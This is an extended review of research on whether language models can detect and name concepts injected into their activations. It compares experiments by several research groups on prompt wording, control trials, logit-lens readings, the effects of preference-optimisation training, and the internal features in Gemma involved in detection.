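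At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers are very weak evidence. At some earlier layers, it said "yes" about itself clearly more often. But even there, at one combination of layer and strength, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed about the cow on 16.3%. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these, which is why Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of detection. However, a raw detection rate includes some tendency to agree, and Lindsey's control questions would not have picked this up, because their factual answers are obvious.

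Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to see which word they favour. On trials where the model answered "no" despite an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as on control trials, before the late layers reversed this. Injections made "yes" less likely on unrelated questions with the answer no, so the effect cannot be a push towards one answer regardless of the question.

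*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* contains a more direct test. Macar and colleagues considered the possibility that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model say "yes", and that these are the ones it "detects". They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and split them into 242 that it detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gave them the direction that best separated the groups on average. Calling that direction d, with length one, they divided each concept vector v into two parts:

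v = (v · d)d + r

The first part is the component of v along d, and r is the rest. For example, if d is (1, 0, 0) and v is (3, 4, 0), the parts are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The researchers then replaced one part with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group and injected the result.

| Concepts | Detection rate, no swap | Part along d swapped | Everything else swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
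| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap had roughly half the full effect. If a push along d were responsible for everything, the first swap would have turned detected concepts into undetected ones and the second would have made no difference. Some of the push might be left in r if d is not exactly the direction that matters, but Macar and colleagues got a similar pattern when they used a regression to find the direction that best predicted detection.

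They also took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. These are exact opposites, so if one pushes the model towards "yes", the other pushes it away. Gemma detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs drawn from the usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs drawn from the others. A push towards "yes" along a single direction can't explain detecting both. A loss of confidence could, because a disturbance in either direction might lower the model's confidence, and so could an anomaly detector that responds to the size of a disturbance.

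Hahami and colleagues' own paper has some of the strongest evidence that injecting a concept does more than push a model towards answering "yes". In one task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths so that any preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task, it identified which of ten sentences contained an injection up to 88% of the time. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help with either task.

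The same small model failed the yes-or-no test completely but did well when it had to compare, so it had information that the yes-or-no question did not elicit. But it succeeded only with injections in roughly the first five to ten of its 32 layers, whereas Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through. An injection at the very start of a network is close to changing the words the model reads, so the two experiments may be measuring different things.

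### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

In the other main experiment, Sridharan told each model that the researcher might have injected a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, and asked whether the model detected one. On some trials Sridharan injected that concept, and on others a very different one, such as "masquerades". A model that could tell which concept had been injected should answer "yes" more often when it matched the one in the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

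Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. The evidence that they fail internality is weak. The model answers in its first word, before it has written anything that could reveal the injection, so whatever affects the answer does so inside the network. The result is also consistent with the models detecting something, since a model that noticed a disturbance but couldn't identify it would say "yes" equally often to both.

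Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice anomalies without introspecting. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on 3.6–53.9% of trials but named the right concept on only 1.3–13.9%. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both models.

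The models' wrong guesses were not close in meaning to the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had detected the concepts only vaguely, one would expect near misses, such as "lakes" for "oceans". Instead, they guessed words for concrete, pleasant and common things, and this remained true of Qwen's guesses after the researchers removed every "apple". Claude may have the same tendency, since "apple" was also a common false alarm in the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.

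Timing supports the same conclusion. Qwen often claimed detection in the first word of its reply. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, and correct ones came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that "apple" is the default guess, and that the model names the injected concept only if the continuing injection has time to overcome that default. On this account, a correct name comes from the same sort of push that made the model say "love".

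They tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, so it was not active while Qwen wrote its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before. As they had predicted, it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and late layers. For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, which include the layers where Qwen detected injections best, the rate did not change significantly, so correct naming there cannot depend on the injection continuing during the reply.

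A co-author of *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) made a related objection to Sridharan, who had also left the injection running while the models answered. In that paper's experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the injection ends before the model starts its reply, but the reply carries up to 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was injected, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald accept that an injection leaves traces in the stored computations on earlier tokens. They doubt that the model recognises those traces as a thought, because traces of "bread" could make the word "bread" more likely without the model recognising anything.

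Detecting and naming also separated in another experiment. Before asking the question, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This helped the models name an injected concept more than it helped them detect one. At the layer where each effect was largest, Qwen's rate of correct names rose by 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by 11.4.

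This does little to undermine Lindsey's claims, since he never said that detecting a concept and naming it depend on the same mechanism. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, also found that Gemma detects and names concepts largely by separate mechanisms. But it does weaken the natural interpretation of a reply such as "I notice a thought about constellations", because the model may have noticed something and then found a word for it the way it finds any other word.

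The wrong guesses are also consistent with a less sceptical account. They come only from trials where the model failed to name the concept, so a model that sometimes read the concept correctly, and guessed "apple" whenever it could not, would produce the same wrong guesses.

### Injected thoughts and odd prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that models detect injections but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on every injection trial and normal on every control trial. A model that reports any unusual state as an injected thought would therefore get a perfect score. To distinguish recognizing an injection from noticing an unusual state, Singh and colleagues needed a trial that was unusual for some other reason.

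They wrote a prompt of about twenty sentences that pushes the model towards a concept using words alone. They first tell the model that it really wants to talk about olives, for example, and then that it is "obsessed with" olives, that olives are life, and that the key to happiness is olives. The usual description of the experiment follows. Nothing is injected on these trials, so the model should answer no when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

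When Gemma 3 27B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had, it reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials and on no ordinary control trials, which resembles Opus 4.1's performance. But it also reported an injection on 48.5% of the trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also reported injections on such trials. Qwen2.5 72B was uninformative because it almost never reported an injection under any condition.

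It is not obvious that these answers are mistakes. The researcher says that a thought may have entered the model's "mind", the prompt has just ordered the model to think of nothing but olives, and "injected thought" is the only available answer that acknowledges this. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a version with three options: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, or neither. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers with one of their two wordings:

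| What the researchers did | Model said "neither" | Model said "injected thought" | Model said "manipulated prompt" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama clearly registered the injections, since it answered "neither" far less often when there was one. But it attributed them to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. With the other wording, it did little better than chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen3 32B mostly chose "neither". Gemma also failed the three-way test. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

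The figures in the table only partly fit that conclusion. If Llama were responding to irregularity in general, it should also have reacted to twenty sentences ordering it to obsess over olives, yet it answered "neither" on most of those trials. Perhaps such a prompt is not unusual for a model trained on a great deal of internet text. But in that case, Llama is responding to something narrower than irregularity in general. Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with "Bread." supports this, because the stray word never led either model to claim an injection on control trials.

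A model could pass the three-way test without introspecting. It can recognise the obsessive prompt by reading it, with no access to its own states. If it notices that something is off but finds nothing strange in the prompt, it can infer that the cause is an injection. Llama failed at this, but the failure may have more to do with understanding the question than with introspection. A stronger model might well pass by reading carefully.

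The depth of the injections also matters. Singh and colleagues tried many layers and used the one where each model was most accurate, which was layer 2 of 80 for Llama 3.1 70B and layer 8 or earlier for the other models. Injections that early are the hardest to tell from changes to the text. It would be more informative to test whether a model can distinguish an odd prompt from an injection two thirds of the way through the network, where Opus 4.1 did best, though only Anthropic can run that test on Claude.

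Singh and colleagues remark that if detection measured introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially more introspective than Claude. The comparison is unfair to Claude, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the concept. But the remark is still a good reason not to rank models by detection rate.

### Whether a monitor has to know the source

If you notice that a tune is stuck in your head, you have noticed something about your own mind, even if you don't know whether you heard it in a shop that morning or it came to you unprompted. The same could be true of a model that represented "this thought about olives does not belong here" without representing whether a researcher or a prompt had put the thought there.

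Singh and colleagues accept this point. In their view, a genuine monitor might detect the content of its states but not where they came from. Conversely, a network might learn to recognise some trace of an injection and report the source correctly without monitoring anything. Neither failing nor passing the three-way test would therefore show whether a model introspects. But the test does undermine the literal claim that a model knows someone has altered its activations.

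Their main requirement is second-order computation, which they illustrate with computer programs. Every program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model always uses its activations, so the question is whether any of them serve as descriptions of the others.

A reliable link between the two is not enough for them. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, and calling it a representation of temperature adds nothing to that explanation. In the same way, an internal signal that rises with every injection and triggers the words "I detect an injected thought" could be just a link in a causal chain. Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that it is more than that:

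- The signal should respond to various kinds of abnormal processing, if "my processing is abnormal" is what it is supposed to mean.
- Other parts of the network should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer or change course.
- It should be possible to separate what the signal means from what usually sets it off. If the trigger is the size of the activations, researchers could try large activations with no injection, and injections that leave the size unchanged.

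These are reasonable things to look for, and the last two could distinguish a monitor from the simple size alarm described earlier. But the demand is strict as a definition. Singh and colleagues take it from one family of theories, in which people know their own minds through a dedicated inner sense or through thoughts about their thoughts. They mention another family, in which people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. If a theory of the second kind is correct, humans may not have the strong form of introspection either, and it would be strange to require it of a language model.

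There is also no agreed test for second-order computation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to detect it directly, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Their position is better understood as a limit on what behaviour can prove than as a finding that models fail to introspect. This limit applies fully to Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation.

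### Default denials and the burden of proof

In a review published on December 4, 2026, Shiller tested various explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller also examined the relationship between accurate answers and denials that come from a model's image of itself, such as a reply that an AI has no thoughts to detect.

Denials of this kind make both the hits and the false alarms harder to interpret. A model might deny an injection because it found nothing, or because it says "no" to any question that implies it has a mind. If the second explanation is right, a perfect record on control trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model would have answered correctly without checking. An injection that merely weakened this habit would then produce "yes" answers only on injection trials, which is the pattern researchers take as evidence of detection.

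The habit could also hide a real ability. If a model detects an injection but denies it because that is how an AI is supposed to talk, its measured detection rate will be too low. Lederman and Mahowald's logit-lens results are consistent with this, since the middle layers often favoured a "yes" that the model never gave. But the results are also consistent with an injection that weakens a denial without overturning it, and the detection rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

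Shiller's doubts about the case for introspection depend partly on a starting assumption that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce it. Someone who thought training was likely to produce introspection would see a faint but genuine signal in the same messy data.

*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives some reasons for Shiller's assumption. In their initial training, models predict text written by people, so knowing about people should be more useful to them than knowing about themselves. Training on human preferences rewards understanding what users like. Training on problems with checkable answers is a more promising source of introspection, because a model might benefit from noticing that it is on the wrong track. But it could usually notice this by rereading what it has written, just as it would check anyone else's work.

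The essay also argues that learning one kind of introspection would not give a model the others. For instance, a network trained to notice its own uncertainty might not be able to notice an injected thought. Lindsey similarly suspects that Claude's results come from several narrow mechanisms rather than a single faculty.

These arguments justify asking for more evidence before calling a result introspection, but they are weaker against an ability that experimenters have already observed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B can identify the stronger of two injections, though nobody trained it to do so.

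### What each side concedes

Hardly any of the sceptics claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. Singh and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that models lack the capacity, and they expect that researchers could train models to tell injections from prompts. Sridharan limits the conclusion to concept injection in open models and notes that some of the 14 responded more strongly to the detection question than to the factual ones. Hahami and colleagues describe introspection as real but dependent on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald go furthest, concluding that open models "seem able to introspect", even though their own results on wrong guesses strongly undercut the models' reports. They count noticing that something is wrong as introspection, even when the model doesn't know what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may detect that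 something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

On the other side, Lindsey describes the capacity as unreliable and dependent on context. Macar and colleagues accept that a push towards "yes" may contribute to detection, and their swap experiment suggests that a single direction accounts for a good part of it. They maintain only that it cannot account for all detection.

Both sides also want the same kind of evidence next. Sridharan argues that genuine introspection would require a circuit that reads a pattern of activations partway through the network, detects that it is anomalous and passes that information on by a route separate from the disturbance. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the processing it monitors, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma as a first step towards finding one.

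## How far the answer depends on the wording and the role

The standard prompt explains the experiment before asking about an injected thought. This may help the model notice an injection, but it also indicates what kind of answer is expected. If a change of wording raises the detection rate, the new wording may have helped the model use an ability it already had, or it may only have suggested an answer.

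Control trials, which have no injection, help to tell these apart. A prompt that only encourages "yes" should make that answer more common on both control and injection trials. If "yes" becomes more common only on injection trials, the extra answers must depend on the activations, since nothing else differs.

### Leaving out the explanation

Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections. In 50 trials, the model said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one. This 22-point gap is about as large as the success rate with the standard prompt, but the answers were much less informative, and only 2 of the 50 suggested awareness of the injected concept. With "amphitheaters" injected, for example, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

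Lindsey concludes that the standard prompt primes the model to detect injections, and that the ability may exist to a lesser degree without it. The prompt's explanation of injected thoughts also seems to prevent false alarms, because "injected thought" has a narrower meaning than "unusual", which could cover almost anything. Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought on control trials.

Of the two wording changes described earlier, allowing a free choice of topic left detection at 18%, while dropping "Answer immediately" hurt performance at telling thoughts from text. With 50 trials, 18% and 20% differ by one success, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the free choice.

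### A signal missing from the answer

*Latent Introspection* is a much larger study of wording. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a vector representing a concept into layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processed a message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply, an empty pair of brackets. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began its answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

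The visible conversation is the same with and without an injection, and the injection ends before the question is asked. Any difference in the answer must therefore come from the model's stored computations on earlier tokens.

Recording probabilities also reveals effects too small to show up in ordinary replies. In an earlier experiment on the same model, described in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Pearson-Vogel (writing as vgel) injected the concept "cat" and let the model finish its answer. The model denied any injected thought, but the injection had raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. Across the nine concepts in the later study, the average probability rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

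The signal was much stronger inside the network. To see it, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, as Lederman and Mahowald did. It applies the model's final output step at an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, W is the matrix that converts h into a score for every possible token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result approximates what the model would have output if it had stopped at that layer.

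A difference between injection and control trials appeared at about layer 48. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" on injection trials approached 100% with the most helpful of the prompts that described the experiment accurately. The last two or three layers then sharply reduced the difference.

This shows that the answer can leave out information the network has, but not that the network reached a correct verdict and then suppressed it. vgel warns that the logit lens can mislead, and in the earlier experiment some "yes" appeared in the late layers even without an injection. The last layers might also do something useful, such as filtering out false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest several causes for the drop, including a tendency to deny learned in post-training, but test none of them.

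### A document that says models can introspect

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It tells the model it may have heard that it is "unable to introspect, but this is incorrect", explains how attention carries information from earlier tokens, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the average probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%.

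The document in the prompt looks leading because it states that models can do what the researcher is about to ask for. The rest of the prompt is even more leading. It gives the odds of an injection as 50%, then states that a concept "has been injected into this message", even on control trials, where nothing was injected. A model that simply believed this statement would always answer yes, but this model almost always answered no on control trials.

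The document made the answer depend much more on the injection. This is clearer in terms of L, the log-odds of "yes" used in the previous section. Without the document, the injection raises L by about 0.4, from −6.2 to −5.8. With the document, it raises L by about 4.4, from −4.8 to −0.4. If the document had only made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of the injection, L would have started at −4.8 and risen by only 0.4, giving a probability of about 1.2%. These calculations use rounded averages, but rounding cannot explain the gap between 1.2% and 39.9%.

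The document might help without teaching the model anything, because the injection covers the whole first message and a longer message gives the model more altered tokens to draw on. To test this, the researchers replaced the document with mock Latin filler of the same length. The injection then raised "yes" from 0.8% to only 4.8%, according to results from the paper's first version that vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. A cheerful text about balcony gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology also helped much less than the original document. Length, a positive tone and the general topic therefore explain little of the document's effect on this model.

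As a further check, the model answered questions unrelated to injections. With the accurate description of the experiment, injections moved its answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but moved its answers to questions that confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With some documents, the answers to the confusing questions moved more than the answer about the injection did. This fits Sridharan's suggestion that an injection weakens whatever answer the model would have given, at least when the model was already unsure.

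Loss of confidence is a weaker explanation for the 39.1-point rise with the introspection document, because that rise was larger than any of the shifts on confusing questions. And across 16 combinations of wording and document, random vectors raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors of the same length.

### How much the model knows about the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which concept was present. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between trials so that a tendency to say "love" would not by itself produce the right number. They included a "no injection" option but left it out of the calculation. They read the answer with the logit lens at layer 62, just before the signal fades.

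They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. Nine equally likely concepts leave log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty. A model that always chose correctly would supply all 3.17 bits, and a model whose answers had nothing to do with the injection would supply none. The formula is

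I = H(answer) − H(answer given concept)

where H is uncertainty in bits. With the accurate description and the introspection document, H(answer) is about 2.06, according to the rates in the paper. It is well below 3.17 because the model gives three quarters of its probability to just two answers, "programming" and "truth". Some of that variation has nothing to do with the injection. Even if you know which concept was injected, about 1.01 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain. The mutual information is therefore 2.06 − 1.01 = 1.05 bits.

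Without the document, it was 0.61 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about 5.9. With the document, it was 1.05 bits, equivalent to narrowing them to about 4.3. The document therefore improved access to the content of the injection as well as detection, which merely encouraging the model to say "yes" would not do.

The average combines very different results for different concepts. The model gave the correct answer a probability of over 95% when the injected concept was "programming" or "truth", but below 0.5% when it was "bread" or "cats". It gave "death" a lower probability when "death" was injected than it did on average across all nine injected concepts. The researchers chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so a random selection might give worse results.

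### Prompts that are wrong, vague or poetic

If the document helps because it gives the model accurate information about itself, false information should help less. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by combining four descriptions of the experiment with five documents or none, making 24 prompts. They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one. The accurate description with the introspection document scored (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

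When the model was falsely told that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to favour a concept, it scored 84% with the introspection document, higher than with the true description. With a vague description that asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it scored 68% without a document and 84% with the mock Latin, which can hardly have taught it anything about introspection.

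The question arguably supplies much of the report's content. When the model agrees that someone has fine-tuned it, the researchers count the answer as correct even though it is false. The model would presumably have agreed just as readily that it had an injected thought if the question had mentioned one. Singh and colleagues' models similarly struggled to tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

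The vague question is also easier for a model to answer correctly without noticing anything wrong. If an injection has made "truth" prominent, "yes" is the right answer when asked whether any concept stands out, even if the model does not represent that concept as out of place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that any of their results show the model monitoring its own states.

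But none of the 24 prompts reveals whether an injection took place. A false description can therefore help a model tell injection trials from control trials only if the model also uses information from its activations. On this view, the wording affects whether the model uses that information and how it describes what it detects. A model that describes an injection wrongly can still have detected it.

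Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the vague wording works, but cannot yet tell which is right. Mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained denial, which a question about salience avoids. Or the network may represent what is prominent at the moment more naturally than what someone has done to its activations.

An earlier result suggested that the accuracy of the prompt matters. When vgel wrongly told the model that the "cat" injection covered only the text between the brackets, the probability of "yes" fell from 53% to 22%. vgel treats this as further evidence of introspection. The fine-tuning story later worked even though it was false, which weakens that argument.

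Some prompts made the model's answers worse than guessing. In vgel and colleagues' results, when the prompt included the accurate description and a poetic document about salience and attention, the model said "yes" with a probability of 47% without an injection and 30% after one. Without the control trials, that 30% would look better than Opus 4.1's result.

Across 24 prompts, those that produced more "yes" answers after an injection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68). Since encouraging "yes" should not help the model pick the right concept, this suggests that good prompts give it better access to real information about the injection. However, the two larger models tested showed no significant correlation. The prompt with the best identification, at 1.66 bits, left detection at chance, so the same prompt can affect detection and identification differently.

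### Seven prompts and six kinds of dialogue

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the effect as robust. Macar and colleagues tested seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3-235B, keeping each model's injection settings the same for every prompt.

| Prompt | What it tells or asks the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Explains injections and gives the odds as 50% | Moderate detection, no false positives |
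| Alternative | Offers a free choice of topic if there is no injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Sceptical | Gives the odds as 20% and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a rigid answer format | Little detection in Gemma, but Qwen still detects injections |
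| Hints | Compares injections to strong associations or a word "on the tip of your tongue" | More false positives and less detection |
| Unprompted | Asks whether the model notices anything unusual, with no explanation | More false positives and less detection |

The model still detects injections under the sceptical prompt, which is good evidence against suggestion because that prompt pushes it towards "no". As with Opus 4.1, the free choice of topic makes it unlikely that the models claim an injection just to talk about the concept. The anti-reward prompt strengthens that evidence because it penalises them for mentioning the concept.

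This robustness has limits. All the prompts in the table that reliably avoided false positives explain the experiment in much the same way. When the researchers removed the explanation, both models did worse, as Opus 4.1 had. The hints did not help, although they resemble the vague wording that worked well on the smaller Qwen model.

Macar and colleagues also varied the role the model plays, using Gemma. An ability that appears only when the model writes as the assistant might belong to that role rather than to the network as a whole. They compared the normal chat format with five alternatives:

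- The same conversation as plain text, without the usual formatting.
- Reversed roles, in which the user is the one who has to detect injections.
- Text with no role labels.
- A dialogue between Alice, a researcher, and Bob, an AI.
- A request for a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state.

The first three alternatives lowered detection but did not eliminate it, and false positives stayed at zero. The Alice and Bob dialogue and the fictional scene led the model to confabulate, which is understandable because a story about an AI examining its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something. Gemma can therefore detect injections outside the assistant role, but its reports become unreliable when the prompt turns them into fiction.

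Even an apparently meaningless detail, such as the trial number in the prompt, can affect the answer. Macar and colleagues used trial numbers from 1 to 10, and found that some numbers outside that range made Gemma report thoughts that were not there. "Trial 30", for instance, reliably made it claim to detect apples, so their false positive rate of zero applies only to the numbers they used.

Researchers who call the effect fragile and those who call it robust are mostly asking different questions about similar data. Macar and colleagues ask whether detection still exceeds false positives when the wording changes. It does for most of their variations, and they call the ability "somewhat robust". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ask how much the result changes, and the effect in their Qwen model ranges from almost nothing to strong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes the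 test as "highly prompt-sensitive" in its models too, but reports evidence of introspection beyond what its controls can explain. The models also differ, so Macar and colleagues' Gemma may be less sensitive to wording than the smaller Qwen.

### What a result from one prompt can support

A detection rate well above the false positive rate, even under a single prompt, shows that information about the injection can reach the model's answer. But that rate may not hold under other prompts. The smaller Qwen model's detection rate was 0.3% under one prompt and 39.9% under another.

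A failure under one prompt is even weaker evidence of what a model can do. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, which on its own would suggest that the model lacked the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the same model and got a balanced accuracy of 55% with the accurate description alone, but 79–94% when they added any of the documents.

The highest-scoring of 24 prompts will usually look better than it is, because its score is partly due to luck. Researchers can correct for this by using one set of concepts to choose the prompt and another to test it, with enough control trials to detect a rise in false alarms.

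Those control trials have to be repeated for every model. With the accurate description, the three models that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested had these balanced accuracies:

| Model | No document | Introspection document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document did suggest the answer to Llama. With it, the model claimed an injection on 97% of control trials, where there was no injection, and its overall score implies that it did so on only about 73% of injection trials. The same document helped both Qwen models use information about the injection, and adding it moved Llama from clearly the best of the three models to the worst.

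## What post-training does to the reports, and the circuits involved

Introspective reports depend on a model's post-training as well as on the wording of the question. Two assistants with the same base model and much the same knowledge can give opposite answers to the same question about injected thoughts if they were post-trained differently.

### One base model, different assistants

Lindsey ran the injected-thoughts test on several base models. They often reported an injection on control trials, and none had a net score (the rate of correct detection and naming minus the false positive rate) above zero. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, described earlier, was no better at distinguishing injection trials from control trials. A base model only continues text, and "yes" is a natural next line in a conversation about a researcher planting thoughts in an AI. An injection may still leave usable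 traces in the model, even if its answers don't reflect them.

Lindsey also compared released Claude models with their helpful-only versions. Each pair shares a base model, so any difference must come from post-training. Some older released models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. The helpful-only versions of Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 all had significantly more true positives than false positives. Some other helpful-only versions produced many false positives, whereas none of the released models produced any in 100 control trials.

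Training a model to refuse therefore seems to suppress some correct reports and prevent many false ones. Anthropic's helpful-only training also emphasizes honesty less, which could explain some of the false alarms.

### Learning from pairs of answers

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when detection appears. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested every copy with Lindsey's 50 concepts. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both had high false positive rates. At one layer and strength, the fine-tuned model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often on injection trials than on control trials. This may be because strong injections garble some replies, which the grader counts as failures to detect.

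After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, false positives fell to about zero and the difference between the two rates rose to +9.8 points.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate the better answer in each pair would raise that answer's probability without regard to the worse one. Preference optimisation instead widens the gap between the two, by minimising

loss = −log σ(β[(log p(better) − log p₀(better)) − (log p(worse) − log p₀(worse))])

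Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant. The loss depends only on how much more the log-probability of the better answer rises than that of the worse one. If training raises both by 2, the terms in the square brackets cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. If it raises the better answer's by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 3, the terms in the brackets add up to 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

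To find out which part of this matters, Macar and colleagues trained their own versions of OLMo on 5,000 of these pairs. All but one started from the supervised checkpoint.

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate | Detected and named correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard preference optimisation | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
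| No frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Preference optimisation straight from the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| "Better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Imitating the better answers, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| Imitating the worse answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| "Better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

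The good results all come from training that compares a better answer with a worse one. Training on the better answers alone is not enough, and neither is training on comparisons with random labels. The good results do not require the frozen copy of the model or the supervised stage.

The model that only imitated the better answers detected and named the concept on 4.6% of injection trials (last column), slightly more often than OLMo's official preference-trained version (3.5%). But its reports are much less reliable, because it also claims injections that never happened. Much of what preference optimisation adds is therefore the ability to say "no" when nothing was injected. A general habit of saying "no" can't explain the difference of +14 points, because it would lower the rate of "yes" answers both with and without an injection and bring the difference to zero. The model must still answer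 "yes" on some injection trials.

The difference remained when any one subject was removed from the data, and training on any one subject alone produced it to some extent. Safety examples are where a model learns to refuse, but removing them still left a difference of +11.5 points. Training on them alone gave +3.8, the lowest figure for any single subject, while multilingual examples alone gave +14.9.

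This is good evidence about OLMo, but the effect vanished (−0.3) when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When Macar and colleagues applied preference optimisation to Gemma's base model, their best version reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished assistant, so most of Gemma's ability must come from training they could not reproduce. The researchers also don't know why learning to compare answers about code or mathematics should help a model notice an injected thought.

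### How Gemma gets from an injection to a "yes"

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers, then replaced the output of each later component, one at a time, with its average from trials without an injection. Most replacements made little difference, but replacing the MLP output at layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Copying that output from an injection trial into a control trial also made the model claim an injection more often. Copying any other component's output had no significant effect.

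The researchers used transcoders to see what the MLPs were computing. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that splits the MLP's computation into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They found that two groups of features mattered.

The process starts with hundreds of thousands of features that the paper calls evidence carriers. They are most concentrated in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each one responds to a particular direction of disturbance. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others are generic, such as features for interjections and changes of topic in informal writing.

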